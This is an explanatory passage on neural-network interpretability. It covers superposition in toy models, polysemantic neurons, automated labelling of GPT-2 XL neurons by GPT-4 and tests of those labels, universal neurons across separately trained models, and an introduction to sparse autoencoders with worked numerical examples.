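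The example counts both for and against the claim that single neurons stand for concepts. The neuron in mixed4c is a good candidate for a car neuron. But someone who labelled each neuron in the next layer by its strongest response would find many dogs and might conclude that the layer had no information about cars. Olah and colleagues read this circuit from the weights and gave no figures for how accurately later layers recover the car, so the circuit is better evidence that the mixing happens than that it works well.

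### Three features in two dimensions

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, which makes it hard to check whether they outnumber the neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. Each input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, known as the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

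h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights in which each column is the direction that represents one feature in the m-dimensional space. To read a feature back, the network multiplies h by that feature's column, adds a bias from the list b, and applies ReLU. Each entry of WᵀW is the overlap between two feature directions, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The overlap is zero when the directions are at right angles. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared differences between x and x′, and errors count more for features that Elhage and colleagues designated as more important.

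Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and its applications, analyse an arrangement in which the three directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

(1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2).

The overlap between any two different directions is −1/2. For example, the overlap between the first and second is 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × √3/2 = −1/2. The overlap of each direction with itself is 1. If the biases are zero and only the first feature is active, with the value 1, the network stores the point (1, 0). The three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and ReLU turns the two negative ones into zero. The network recovers the input exactly, even though it stores only two numbers for three features.

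If the first two features are both active, the network stores the sum of their directions, (1/2, √3/2). The readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, which become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The output has the right features, but at half their strength. If all three are active, the directions cancel out and the network stores (0, 0), as it does for an empty input.

| Active features | Stored point | Readings after ReLU | Share of inputs if each feature is active 1% of the time |
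|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 97.03% |
| One (here the first) | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 2.94% |
| Two (here the first and second) | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.03% |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.0001% |

The last column assumes that the features occur independently. About 2.97% of inputs then contain at least one active feature, and the network distorts about 1% of those. Two dedicated neurons would reproduce the first two features perfectly but lose the third, which is active in about a third of the inputs that contain any active feature. The average squared error is about 0.00015 with shared directions and more than 60 times as large, 0.01, with dedicated neurons.

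This advantage depends on the features being rare. If each feature is active a third of the time, the triangular directions do no better than giving two features their own neurons and guessing a constant value for the third. If the features are active more often, the dedicated neurons do better.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions to represent red, green and blue. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, is stored at the same point as a salmon colour with full red and two thirds of full green and blue, so no later calculation can use that point alone to tell them apart. But if every colour contains at most two of the three components, each colour has its own point.

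### From dedicated to shared directions

Elhage and colleagues explain why training sometimes produces shared directions by comparing two costs. In a version of the toy network without ReLU, the error is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²,

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, ‖Wᵢ‖ is its length, and Iᵢ is its importance. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out. The second is the cost of interference, which occurs when one active feature changes the reading of another. Without ReLU, it never pays to represent more features than there are dimensions. With ReLU and zero biases, a single active feature causes interference only where an overlap is positive, since ReLU removes negative readings. The overlaps of −1/2 in the triangle therefore cost nothing until two features are active together.

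"Toy Models of Superposition" describes small networks trained to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

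The smallest case has two features and one dimension. A dedicated scheme stores the first feature and ignores the second. A shared scheme stores the first minus the second, so a positive number means the first feature and a negative number means the second. Shi and colleagues calculate the error of each scheme when each feature is 1 (active) with probability p and 0 otherwise. The dedicated scheme misses the second feature whenever it occurs, for an average error of p. The shared scheme misses both features when both are active, because they cancel out, and makes no other errors, so its average error is 2p². With p = 0.01, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002.

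Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size over a range of sparsities and importances, and found abrupt boundaries between three outcomes: the network ignores the second feature, stores it in a shared direction, or gives it the only dimension. They call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. The best solution jumps instead of changing gradually because the error of one arrangement becomes larger than that of another. In larger toy networks, features that tend to occur together receive separate directions where possible, while features that never occur together often receive opposite ones. This is consistent with the combination of cars and dogs in InceptionV1.

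The one-dimensional case also shows that a poor score on a linear test for a hidden feature does not prove that the feature is absent. ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly when they are rare. But Shi and colleagues show that a linear readout, which only rescales the stored number and adds a constant, can explain at most half of the variation in either feature, however rare they are.

### How many features fit

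A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. If the directions can overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with m, roughly as exp(C · m), where C depends on how much overlap is acceptable. Directions spread evenly in all orientations have an average squared overlap of 1/m. In 1,000 dimensions, two of them therefore typically overlap by only about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the triangle.

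A layer can use an exponential number of features only if few are active at once, because small overlaps add up. Ivanitskiy and colleagues worked out how many can be active at once in a simplified version of the toy model, where features are either on or off and the network only has to recover which ones are on. If the active features are chosen at random and the directions are well spread, the limit is on the order of m/log n. If recovery has to succeed for every possible selection, even the best-spread directions allow only about √m when features greatly outnumber dimensions.

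One of their examples shows where the stricter limit comes from. They place 50 features in 25 dimsensions so that every overlap is either 1/7 or −1/7. If k features are active, the reading of an inactive feature can be as high as k/7, and the reading of an active one can be as low as 1 − (k − 1)/7. With three active features, these values are 3/7 and 5/7, so a threshold between them always separates active from inactive. With four, both are 4/7, and no threshold works for some selections. Still, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show the method working on a selection of six, because positive and negative overlaps usually cancel partly.

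### Pure and mixed neurons in the same network

The toy networks described so far have no ReLU in their compressed layer, so its individual coordinates have no special status. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with a ReLU in the hidden layer to compute the absolute value of each feature, a task that requires the ReLU. The natural solution uses two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They gave the network 100 features but only 40 neurons.

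When the features were active at least 30% of the time, every neuron served a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons had become slightly mixed, and at 0.1%, all were highly polysemantic. In between, there were both pure and mixed neurons, and the pure ones tended to serve the most important features. InceptionV1 also has both kinds, such as its dog-head neuron and its cat-and-car neuron. If the same principle holds there, a network trained to distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog would probably have a pure dog-head neuron, and its pure neurons would not be representative of the rest.

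Many neurons in the toy network had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for several others. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature, while weaker ones came from a mixture of features. Such a neuron would look monosemantic to anyone who saw only its top-ranking examples. This may partly explain why the supposed object detectors that Gale and colleagues tested had impressive top images but high false-alarm rates.

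Elhage and colleagues also point out that polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1. Their theory accounts for this because later layers detect more specific things, such as floppy ears, which are rarer than edges. But researchers already knew about the pattern, so it supports the theory less than a successful prediction would. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what carries over from toy models to real networks, and they are particularly doubtful about the neat geometric shapes.

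### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition produces polysemantic neurons in the toy models, but such neurons can also arise without it. Shi and colleagues give a simple example with two features and two neurons, which is enough neurons for each feature to have its own. In that arrangement, the features' directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives approximately (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron is now polysemantic because it depends on both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement without loss.

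*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemanticity in general to such changes of axes. This explanation works well for layers whose axes have no special status, but less well for layers with ReLU. It also doesn't explain why Bau and colleagues found so many more concept detectors among AlexNet's neurons than among random mixtures of them.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on small networks with at least as many neurons as features. Training starts from random weights, so several features may happen to start closest to the same neuron. A penalty that favours sparse activations, or noise during training, can then keep them there. If each of 100 features settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons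 would remain unused. Lecomte and colleagues called this phenomenon incidental polysemanticity. They established the mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

Some of the polysemanticity that researchers measure may come from how they count it. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron in the language model GPT-2 as polysemantic if it is among the most active 30% for more than one category of text. For favourable and unfavourable film reviews, these groups of neurons overlapped by more than 60%. But two random groups of this size would overlap by 30%, and the two kinds of review share much of their vocabulary. A neuron that responds only to the word "film" could therefore count as polysemantic.

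*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines a related problem with words that have several meanings. A neuron that responds to both a river bank and a financial bank might be detecting the word "bank" before the model distinguishes the two meanings. The study found that shared word forms explained most of what the usual measures counted as superposition, and only a small remainder was genuine. This explanation doesn't apply to neuron 4e:55, since photographs of cats and cars have no word in common.

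Each cause calls for a different remedy. If the features are merely rotated away from the neurons, a new set of axes, no more numerous than the neurons, can separate them completely. If two features share a neuron by chance, another training run might put them on separate neurons. In superposition, the layer has more features than neurons, so researchers need a longer list of overlapping directions. They use sparse autoencoders, described in a later section, to try to learn such a list.

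Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of feature directions instead of neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single procedure must be able to recover all the features to a stated accuracy. To show that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, researchers also have to count more recoverable features than dimensions. A list of unrelated things that excite one neuron doesn't show that any of these conditions hold. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition, rotation or chance.

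A recent experiment suggests that a shortage of neurons partly causes polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues report that Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into smaller ones with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of non-zero weights constant. On logical tasks, this reduced polysemanticity and improved accuracy, and accuracy improved most where neurons had represented the most features. Adding neurons also improved several image classifiers. This is more direct evidence than a resemblance between toy and real networks, although extra neurons could also make features less likely to share a neuron by chance.

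### Computing with shared neurons

A network stores features, and each layer also computes new features from old ones. *Compressed Computation* (2025) criticises the early toy models for concentrating on representing features while performing largely trivial computations. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing is much more demanding than storing.

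They studied networks whose outputs are logical ANDs of two inputs, such as "there is a wheel and there is a window". The inputs, the outputs and the calculation in between all share neurons. They proved that computing n of these ANDs requires at least on the order of √(n log n) neurons, so m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m of them. They also constructed networks that come within a logarithmic factor of this limit when only a few input features are active.

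The lower limit follows from a counting argument. Suppose that a network must be able to compute any list of ANDs, in any order, if its weights are set suitably. Ten ANDs can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the weights must hold at least 22 bits to specify one order. For n ANDs, the number of bits grows in proportion to n log n. A layer that connects m neurons to m others has m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m² must be at least on the order of n log n, so m must be at least on the order of √(n log n).

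For a million features, ignoring constant factors, √n is 1,000 and √(n log n) is about 4,500. Merely storing the same features, with only a few active at a time, takes on the order of log n dimensions, or about 20. The result is moderately good news for people who hope to understand networks. Before it, there was no proof that the number of features a layer computes must be less than exponential in the number of neurons, and nobody could examine an exponentially long list. A limit close to the square of the number of neurons still permits far more features than neurons, but researchers could at least plan for it.

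Shi and colleagues stress that the result applies to a network design that must handle every task in a large family, and that a network built for one task may need fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues (2024), for example, proved that one layer can compute all possible pairs of d inputs at once with a number of neurons that grows only as log⁸ d, if each input arrives on its own neuron. But such formulas describe what happens as d becomes extremely large. For a million inputs, log⁸ d is about 25 billion, so the formula is little help in understanding networks of realistic size.

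A construction also doesn't show that training would find it. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a small network that seemed to have learned such a solution. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 features. It performed better than a network could by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a flaw in the set-up, which had mixed small amounts of other features into the correct answers. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

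Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the corrected task. With the usual squared error, it handled half the features and dropped the others. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, which penalises a few large errors more than many small ones, the network learned to share its neurons among the features. Each feature used between five and seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron handled between 10 and 12 features. To test this, they copied the activation pattern of one feature onto the neurons of another, and the network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried. They also replaced the trained weights with an approximation that depended on just three numbers. Its error was at most 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 56 times for a random network.

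No neuron in this network stands for a single feature, so the claim that single neurons stand for concepts is false here. The network is still understandable, because the explanation in terms of groups of neurons predicts what happens when researchers intervene and reproduces most of the network's performance. So polysemantic neurons alone don't make a network incomprehensible. But this network is tiny, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim knew all 100 features in advance.

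Even with a complete list of features, the connections between them can be misleading. In the triangle example, WᵀW contains a weight of −1/2 between red and green only because three directions have to fit into a plane. The weight does not mean that red is evidence against green. In a large network, researchers would have to separate weights like this from useful ones. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such weights a central obstacle to moving from explaining single answers to explaining how a model works in general.

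## Labelling every neuron in GPT-2

Olah and colleagues chose which neurons to study, and Elhage and colleagues built networks small enough to inspect completely. Neither approach shows how many neurons in a working language model match a concept. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out by labelling every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. People could not read through that many, so a much larger model, GPT-4, wrote the labels and helped to grade them.

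### Explaining, simulating and scoring

Bills and colleagues first ran GPT-2 XL on a large collection of text and recorded each neuron's activation at every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the collection as 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from the model's training data. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations, with a number beside every token, and wrote a short description such as "days of the week".

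GPT-4 then received only the description and some new excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. This step is called simulation. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations s and the real activations a:

score = cov(s, a) ÷ (σ(s) · σ(a)).

Here cov is the covariance, the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means, and σ is the standard deviation. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

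Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 at the token "2000" and 0 everywhere else, but GPT-4 describes it as detecting "the years 2000 and 2001". In an excerpt of ten tokens that contains each year once, the simulation predicts 10 at both years and 0 at the other eight tokens. The covariance of the simulated and real activations is 8 and their standard deviations are 4 and 3, so the score is 8/12, or about 0.67. In an excerpt that contains "2000" but not "2001", the same description would score 1.

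Squaring the score gives the share of the variation in the real activations that the predictions account for, after the best linear rescaling. A score of 0.8 means they account for 64%, and a score of about 0.71 means they account for half.

A high correlation does not show that the description captures what the neuron does for the model. Bills and colleagues therefore also used a more expensive test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how far GPT-2's predictions of the next token moved. They compared this with the shift from replacing the activations with their average:

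ablation score = 1 − (shift with simulated activations ÷ shift with average activation).

If the shifts are 0.02 and 0.05, the ablation score is 0.6. Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute for this test.

### How many neurons matched their descriptions

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that the "vast majority" of descriptions scored poorly. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, count about 1,700 at the same threshold. These counts are between 0.3% and 0.6% of all the neurons. Atkinson and Feucht mention that a score of 0.718 is higher than the scores for roughly 98.5% of the neurons, so only about 4,600 neurons had descriptions that accounted for at least slightly more than half of the variation. This is consistent with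 a later count of 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, above half.

The typical neuron scored much lower, with an average of 0.147 in layer 10. Lee and colleagues reran the method on random neurons from all 48 layers, using GPT-4 to write the descriptions and the weaker GPT-3.5 to simulate the activations, and got an average of 0.12. A description with that score accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in a neuron's activations.

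Scores were also lower in later layers. According to Lee and colleagues, the 1,000 best-described neurons were mostly in the early layers, where many neurons respond to a particular word. OpenAI considered most of the well-described neurons "not very interesting". When Bills and colleagues applied the method to models larger than GPT-2 XL, scores dropped sharply, possibly because later layers are harder to describe. This suggests that the neurons of current models, which are far larger, would be harder to label.

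### What a low score can mean

A low score shows that a particular description failed, but not why. The neuron may be polysemantic, so that no short description fits it. It may respond to one thing that takes a paragraph to describe, or that people have no word for. GPT-4 may also have missed a simple pattern, or written a good description and then simulated the neuron badly.

GPT-4 was part of the problem. OpenAI found that it wrote worse explanations than people did, and that scores improved when it looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations. Stronger explaining models also scored higher. But Lee and colleagues found little benefit from a stronger explaining model in one comparison. A simpler prompt raised GPT-3.5's average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125, while GPT-4 scored between 0.119 and 0.124 with every prompt they tried. GPT-3.5 did all the simulating, and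 it may have been unable to use GPT-4's better explanations.

Researchers can test the explaining model on artificial units whose meaning is already known. Atkinson and Feucht describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who built units that respond to a stated theme, such as mathematics or sarcasm, and asked a language model to work out the theme from short phrases that activated them. It succeeded for 88% of the units, and for about 67% when the researchers added noise or restricted the phrases. The phrases came from the same data as the themes, which probably made the task easier. Still, the result suggests that a language model can often identify a simple concept when a unit responds to one.

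A search for better directions in layer 10 gives the clearest evidence that the low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves, not just to GPT-4's weakness. Bills and colleagues started with a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, and then adjusted the direction to bring its activations closer to the simulated ones. Repeating this gave an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The layer therefore contains directions that are much easier to describe than its neurons. The search favoured the easiest directions because it was designed to raise the score, and it doesn't show that the model uses them.

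### One abstract concept or several

Like the imagined entropy detector, a neuron that looks polysemantic may represent a single concept that people fail to recognise. *Shiva's Right Foot's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a neuron in GPT-2 XL that is active in both instructions for whipping cream and passages of erotic fiction. The writer interprets it as representing a general concept of pleasure.

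On this view, researchers exaggerate how many neurons are polysemantic. A neuron that seems to respond to a mixture of things often responds to one abstract idea with many instances, such as the closing remarks of a sales email, or contemporary fears that resemble science fiction, including conspiracy theories about 5G. More specific concepts are combinations of such ideas. Klezmer, for example, might combine "traditional music", "Jewish" and "clarinet". Whether something looks polysemantic also depends on one's language. The English word "gate" might look polysemantic to people who have separate words for pedestrian and vehicle gates.

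This could be true of many neurons, but it's easy to invent a common theme after seeing the examples. If the neuron represents pleasure, it should also respond to a hot bath or a massage in a passage that doesn't mention cream. According to Shiva's Right Foot, the word "cream" is the main link between the two kinds of text, which suggests that the neuron represents a word rather than an abstract idea. The low scores in GPT-2 XL are also some evidence against this view. One problem Bills and colleagues noticed was that GPT-4's descriptions were too broad. If most neurons represented a broad concept, broad descriptions should have scored better, unless GPT-4 usually chose the wrong ones.

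### Testing the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues examined 300 of the descriptions that scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description, and the researchers put them into sentences to see whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and checked whether those fitted the description.

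On average, a neuron was active for only 64% of the words that fitted its description, and only 50% of the words that activated it fitted that description. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. One labelled "color-related words" responded to violet and pink but not to magenta. Within this group, descriptions with higher scores did no better in the new test.

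The original score missed such errors because Bills and colleagues calculated it from only ten excerpts, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. For example, the neuron that responds only to "2000" has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1% of excerpts contain "2001", there is about a 5% chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does. The description will therefore usually get a perfect score, although half of it is wrong.

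Defenders of the labels can object that Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a response. A neuron may respond strongly to its main concept and faintly to many other things, as the neurons in the toy networks did. Faint responses could explain why so many of the activating words didn't fit the labels, but the low threshold makes it harder to explain why "Thursday" produced no response.

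Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affect what the model does. They used tasks that GPT-2 XL performs perfectly, such as changing the tense of a verb or naming a country's capital. They ran the model on one input but set chosen neurons to the activations they have on another input. For example, if some neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

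On most tasks, neurons whose labels named the relevant concept had no more effect than randomly selected neurons. Labels about numbers did better than chance, but still far worse than simply choosing neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant tokens. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is still 1,280 neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected. Redundancy could explain this result if other neurons carry the same information. It doesn't explain as well why whole groups of labelled neurons did no better than random groups.

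Some of the labels are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations may be better written in a programming language, although people would then need training to read them.

### A different concept in every collection of text

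The examples that activate a neuron most strongly also depend on which text researchers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues noticed this in BERT, an earlier language model from Google (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, other Wikipedia sentences, and novels.

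In the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about what songs mean. In the question-answering passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who searched only one of these collections would have had a clear and convincing label for the neuron.

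To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how they had chosen each set. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

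They trace this illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activation vectors, so they form clusters, and the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same cluster. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in a country may all belong to one fishing village, even though "north" doesn't mean "fishing". Each collection of text also occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different cluster in each collection. The annotators contributed too, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

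The high rate for random directions is weaker evidence against the concept-neuron claim than it appears. The "neurons" in this study were the 768 entries of BERT's final output vector, which resemble entries of the residual stream, so there was little reason to expect them to differ from random directions. The rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues suggests that neurons with their own nonlinear function do differ.

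The inconsistency between collections is a more serious problem for the GPT-2 labels, because GPT-4 wrote them from a handful of top excerpts. Drawing the excerpts from GPT-2's broad training data reduces the risk, but OpenAI warns that even high-scoring descriptions could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some patterns that held across all four collections. They sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. The frequency did so in all four collections for 1.9% of neuron-word pairs. If the order of the groups were random and independent in each collection, this would happen for fewer than one in ten million pairs. But the words that most often followed this pattern were common ones such as "can", "is" and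 "are", which are very different from a concept like "song titles".

### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

Researchers can also look for meaningful neurons without having a person or a model describe them. If a neuron represents something useful for predicting text, a second model trained from different random weights might develop a similar one. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using five versions of GPT2-medium, a smaller relative of GPT-2 XL, each trained from different random weights. They ran all five on 100 million tokens and compared each neuron's activations in one model with those of every neuron in the other four.

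Among so many neurons, some will match by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also compared each neuron with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer of the other models, and subtracted one result from the other:

excess correlation = average best match with a neuron − average best match with a random mixture.

If a neuron's best matches in the other models have an average correlation of 0.8, and its best matches among random mixtures average 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.6. A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In one copy of GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from a different family.

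These neurons usually had clear interpretations. Many of them responded to one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, there was a neuron that responded most to the letter on its own and less strongly to words that begin with it. Others responded to medical texts, to places in Canada or Japan, or to tokens that came right after a token containing a comma. Universal neurons were also active less often than other neurons in the same layer but occasionally had very high activations, as expected of neurons that each detect one uncommon thing.

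Some universal neurons are easier to understand through their effect on the output. One makes the model less likely to predict numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Another, in the last layer, barely favours any particular word, but raising its activation generally makes the model less certain of its prediction. GPT-4 would have struggled to label this neuron correctly, because Bills and colleagues showed it only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect on the output.

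Gurnee and colleagues took the low percentages as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. There could be more concept neurons than their figures show, because a neuron in one model could represent a concept that another model spreads over several. The researchers also acknowledge that there is no principled reason for the 0.5 threshold. But a method that needs no descriptions also singled out only a small percentage of neurons.

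*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked this small group of universal neurons during the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early, and more than 80% of them remained universal at later stages. Ablating them made the models' predictions significantly worse. These tests covered groups of neurons, so they don't establish what any single neuron contributes. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates, including 105 neurons that responded to the start of a text, which may be why removing only one often has little effect.

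### Longer descriptions and better tests

Researchers have since tried to relax the assumption that each neuron needs one short label. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) allows several descriptions for the same unit. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's activations into separate meanings before describing them, and reports higher correlations than methods that write one description in a single pass. If a list of several meanings predicts a neuron's activations well, that is evidence that the neuron does not stand for one concept.

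*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, by Haider and colleagues, suggests that the level of activation can separate a neuron's meanings. They found that a neuron's activations for different concepts often form groups with little overlap, so a moderate activation might indicate one concept and a high activation another. Descriptions based only on the highest activations would miss the concept indicated by moderate ones. *ADAG* (2026) addresses the other gap in the GPT-2 labels by describing both the input tokens that activate neurons and the output tokens that those neurons promote or suppress.

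The scores are less reliable than they looked in 2023. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, points out that a high score may reflect the simulating model's skill at matching patterns rather than a good description. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) scored features found by sparse autoencoders, rather than single neurons, in trained models and in copies with random weights. In many settings, the usual measures did not distinguish the two. A good score therefore needs to be compared with scores from an untrained model before it counts as evidence that training produced a concept.

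Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that most of the variation in results comes from how the labelling and scoring are set up. Lee and colleagues had earlier selected neurons that scored above 0.35 in the original study. With the same prompt and the same explaining model, those neurons averaged only 0.23 when GPT-3.5 did the simulating.

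## Replacing neurons with learned features

Bills and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that were far easier to describe than its neurons, but they searched for one direction at a time and optimized each for how well it could be described. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns thousands or millions of directions at once, without using descriptions. Anthropic tried the method on a model with only 512 neurons in 2023 and on one of its commercial models in 2024.

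In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues say they first tried a simpler idea, training a model whose neurons each respond to one thing. They forced the model to activate very few neurons at a time, in the extreme case only one. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain why with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Suppose that text comes in four equally common contexts, each followed by its own word. If the neuron is on in only one context, the model can predict that word with certainty, but in the other three it has to split its probability evenly among three words. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word, so it averages ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two contexts, the model splits its probability between two words in every context, and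 the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two contexts. Language models are trained on this kind of loss, so Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to get neurons that each stand for one thing and instead looked for directions that do so in a trained model.

### From a mixed activation to two features

An SAE takes a layer's activation vector x and calculates a longer list of feature activations f, most of which should be zero:

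f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Here b_pre is a constant vector that the SAE learns and subtracts first. Each row of W_enc determines what one feature responds to, and b_enc raises or lowers the feature's threshold. This step is the encoder. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the features alone:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature and has a length of one. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise the average of

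‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation of the features, and λ sets how heavily. Researchers want few features to be active, but the number of active features changes in jumps, which gives training no gradient to follow, so they penalise the total, which changes more smoothly. If the columns could have any length, training could lower the penalty without making fewer features active, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

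For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and its SAE has four features. The activation vector is (5, 4) and b_pre is (3, 3), so subtracting b_pre gives the encoder's input, (2, 1). Suppose also that b_enc is zero and each row of W_enc equals the corresponding feature's direction.

| Feature | Direction | Reading | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 | 2 |
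| Numbers | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Poetry | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2 | 0 |
| Dialogue | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1 | 0 |

The SAE has rewritten the mixed activation as legal text at strength 2 and numbers at strength 1. The decoder calculates 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1) and adds b_pre, which gives (5, 4) again. One neuron's activation is not enough to work out these strengths. For example, the first neuron would also have an activation of 5 if numbers were present at strength 2.5 and there were no legal text.

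With λ = 0.1, the error is zero and the penalty is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The SAE can slightly reduce the sum of the two by lowering both activations by 0.05, which adds 0.005 to the error but cuts the penalty by 0.01. SAEs of this kind therefore systematically underestimate how active their features are, a problem researchers call shrinkage.

The training procedure does not label the features. People or language models have to do that afterwards, as they do with neurons, and the labels need the same kinds of tests.

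### An Arabic feature that no neuron matches

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers collected 8 billion activation vectors and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features, focusing on one with 4,096.

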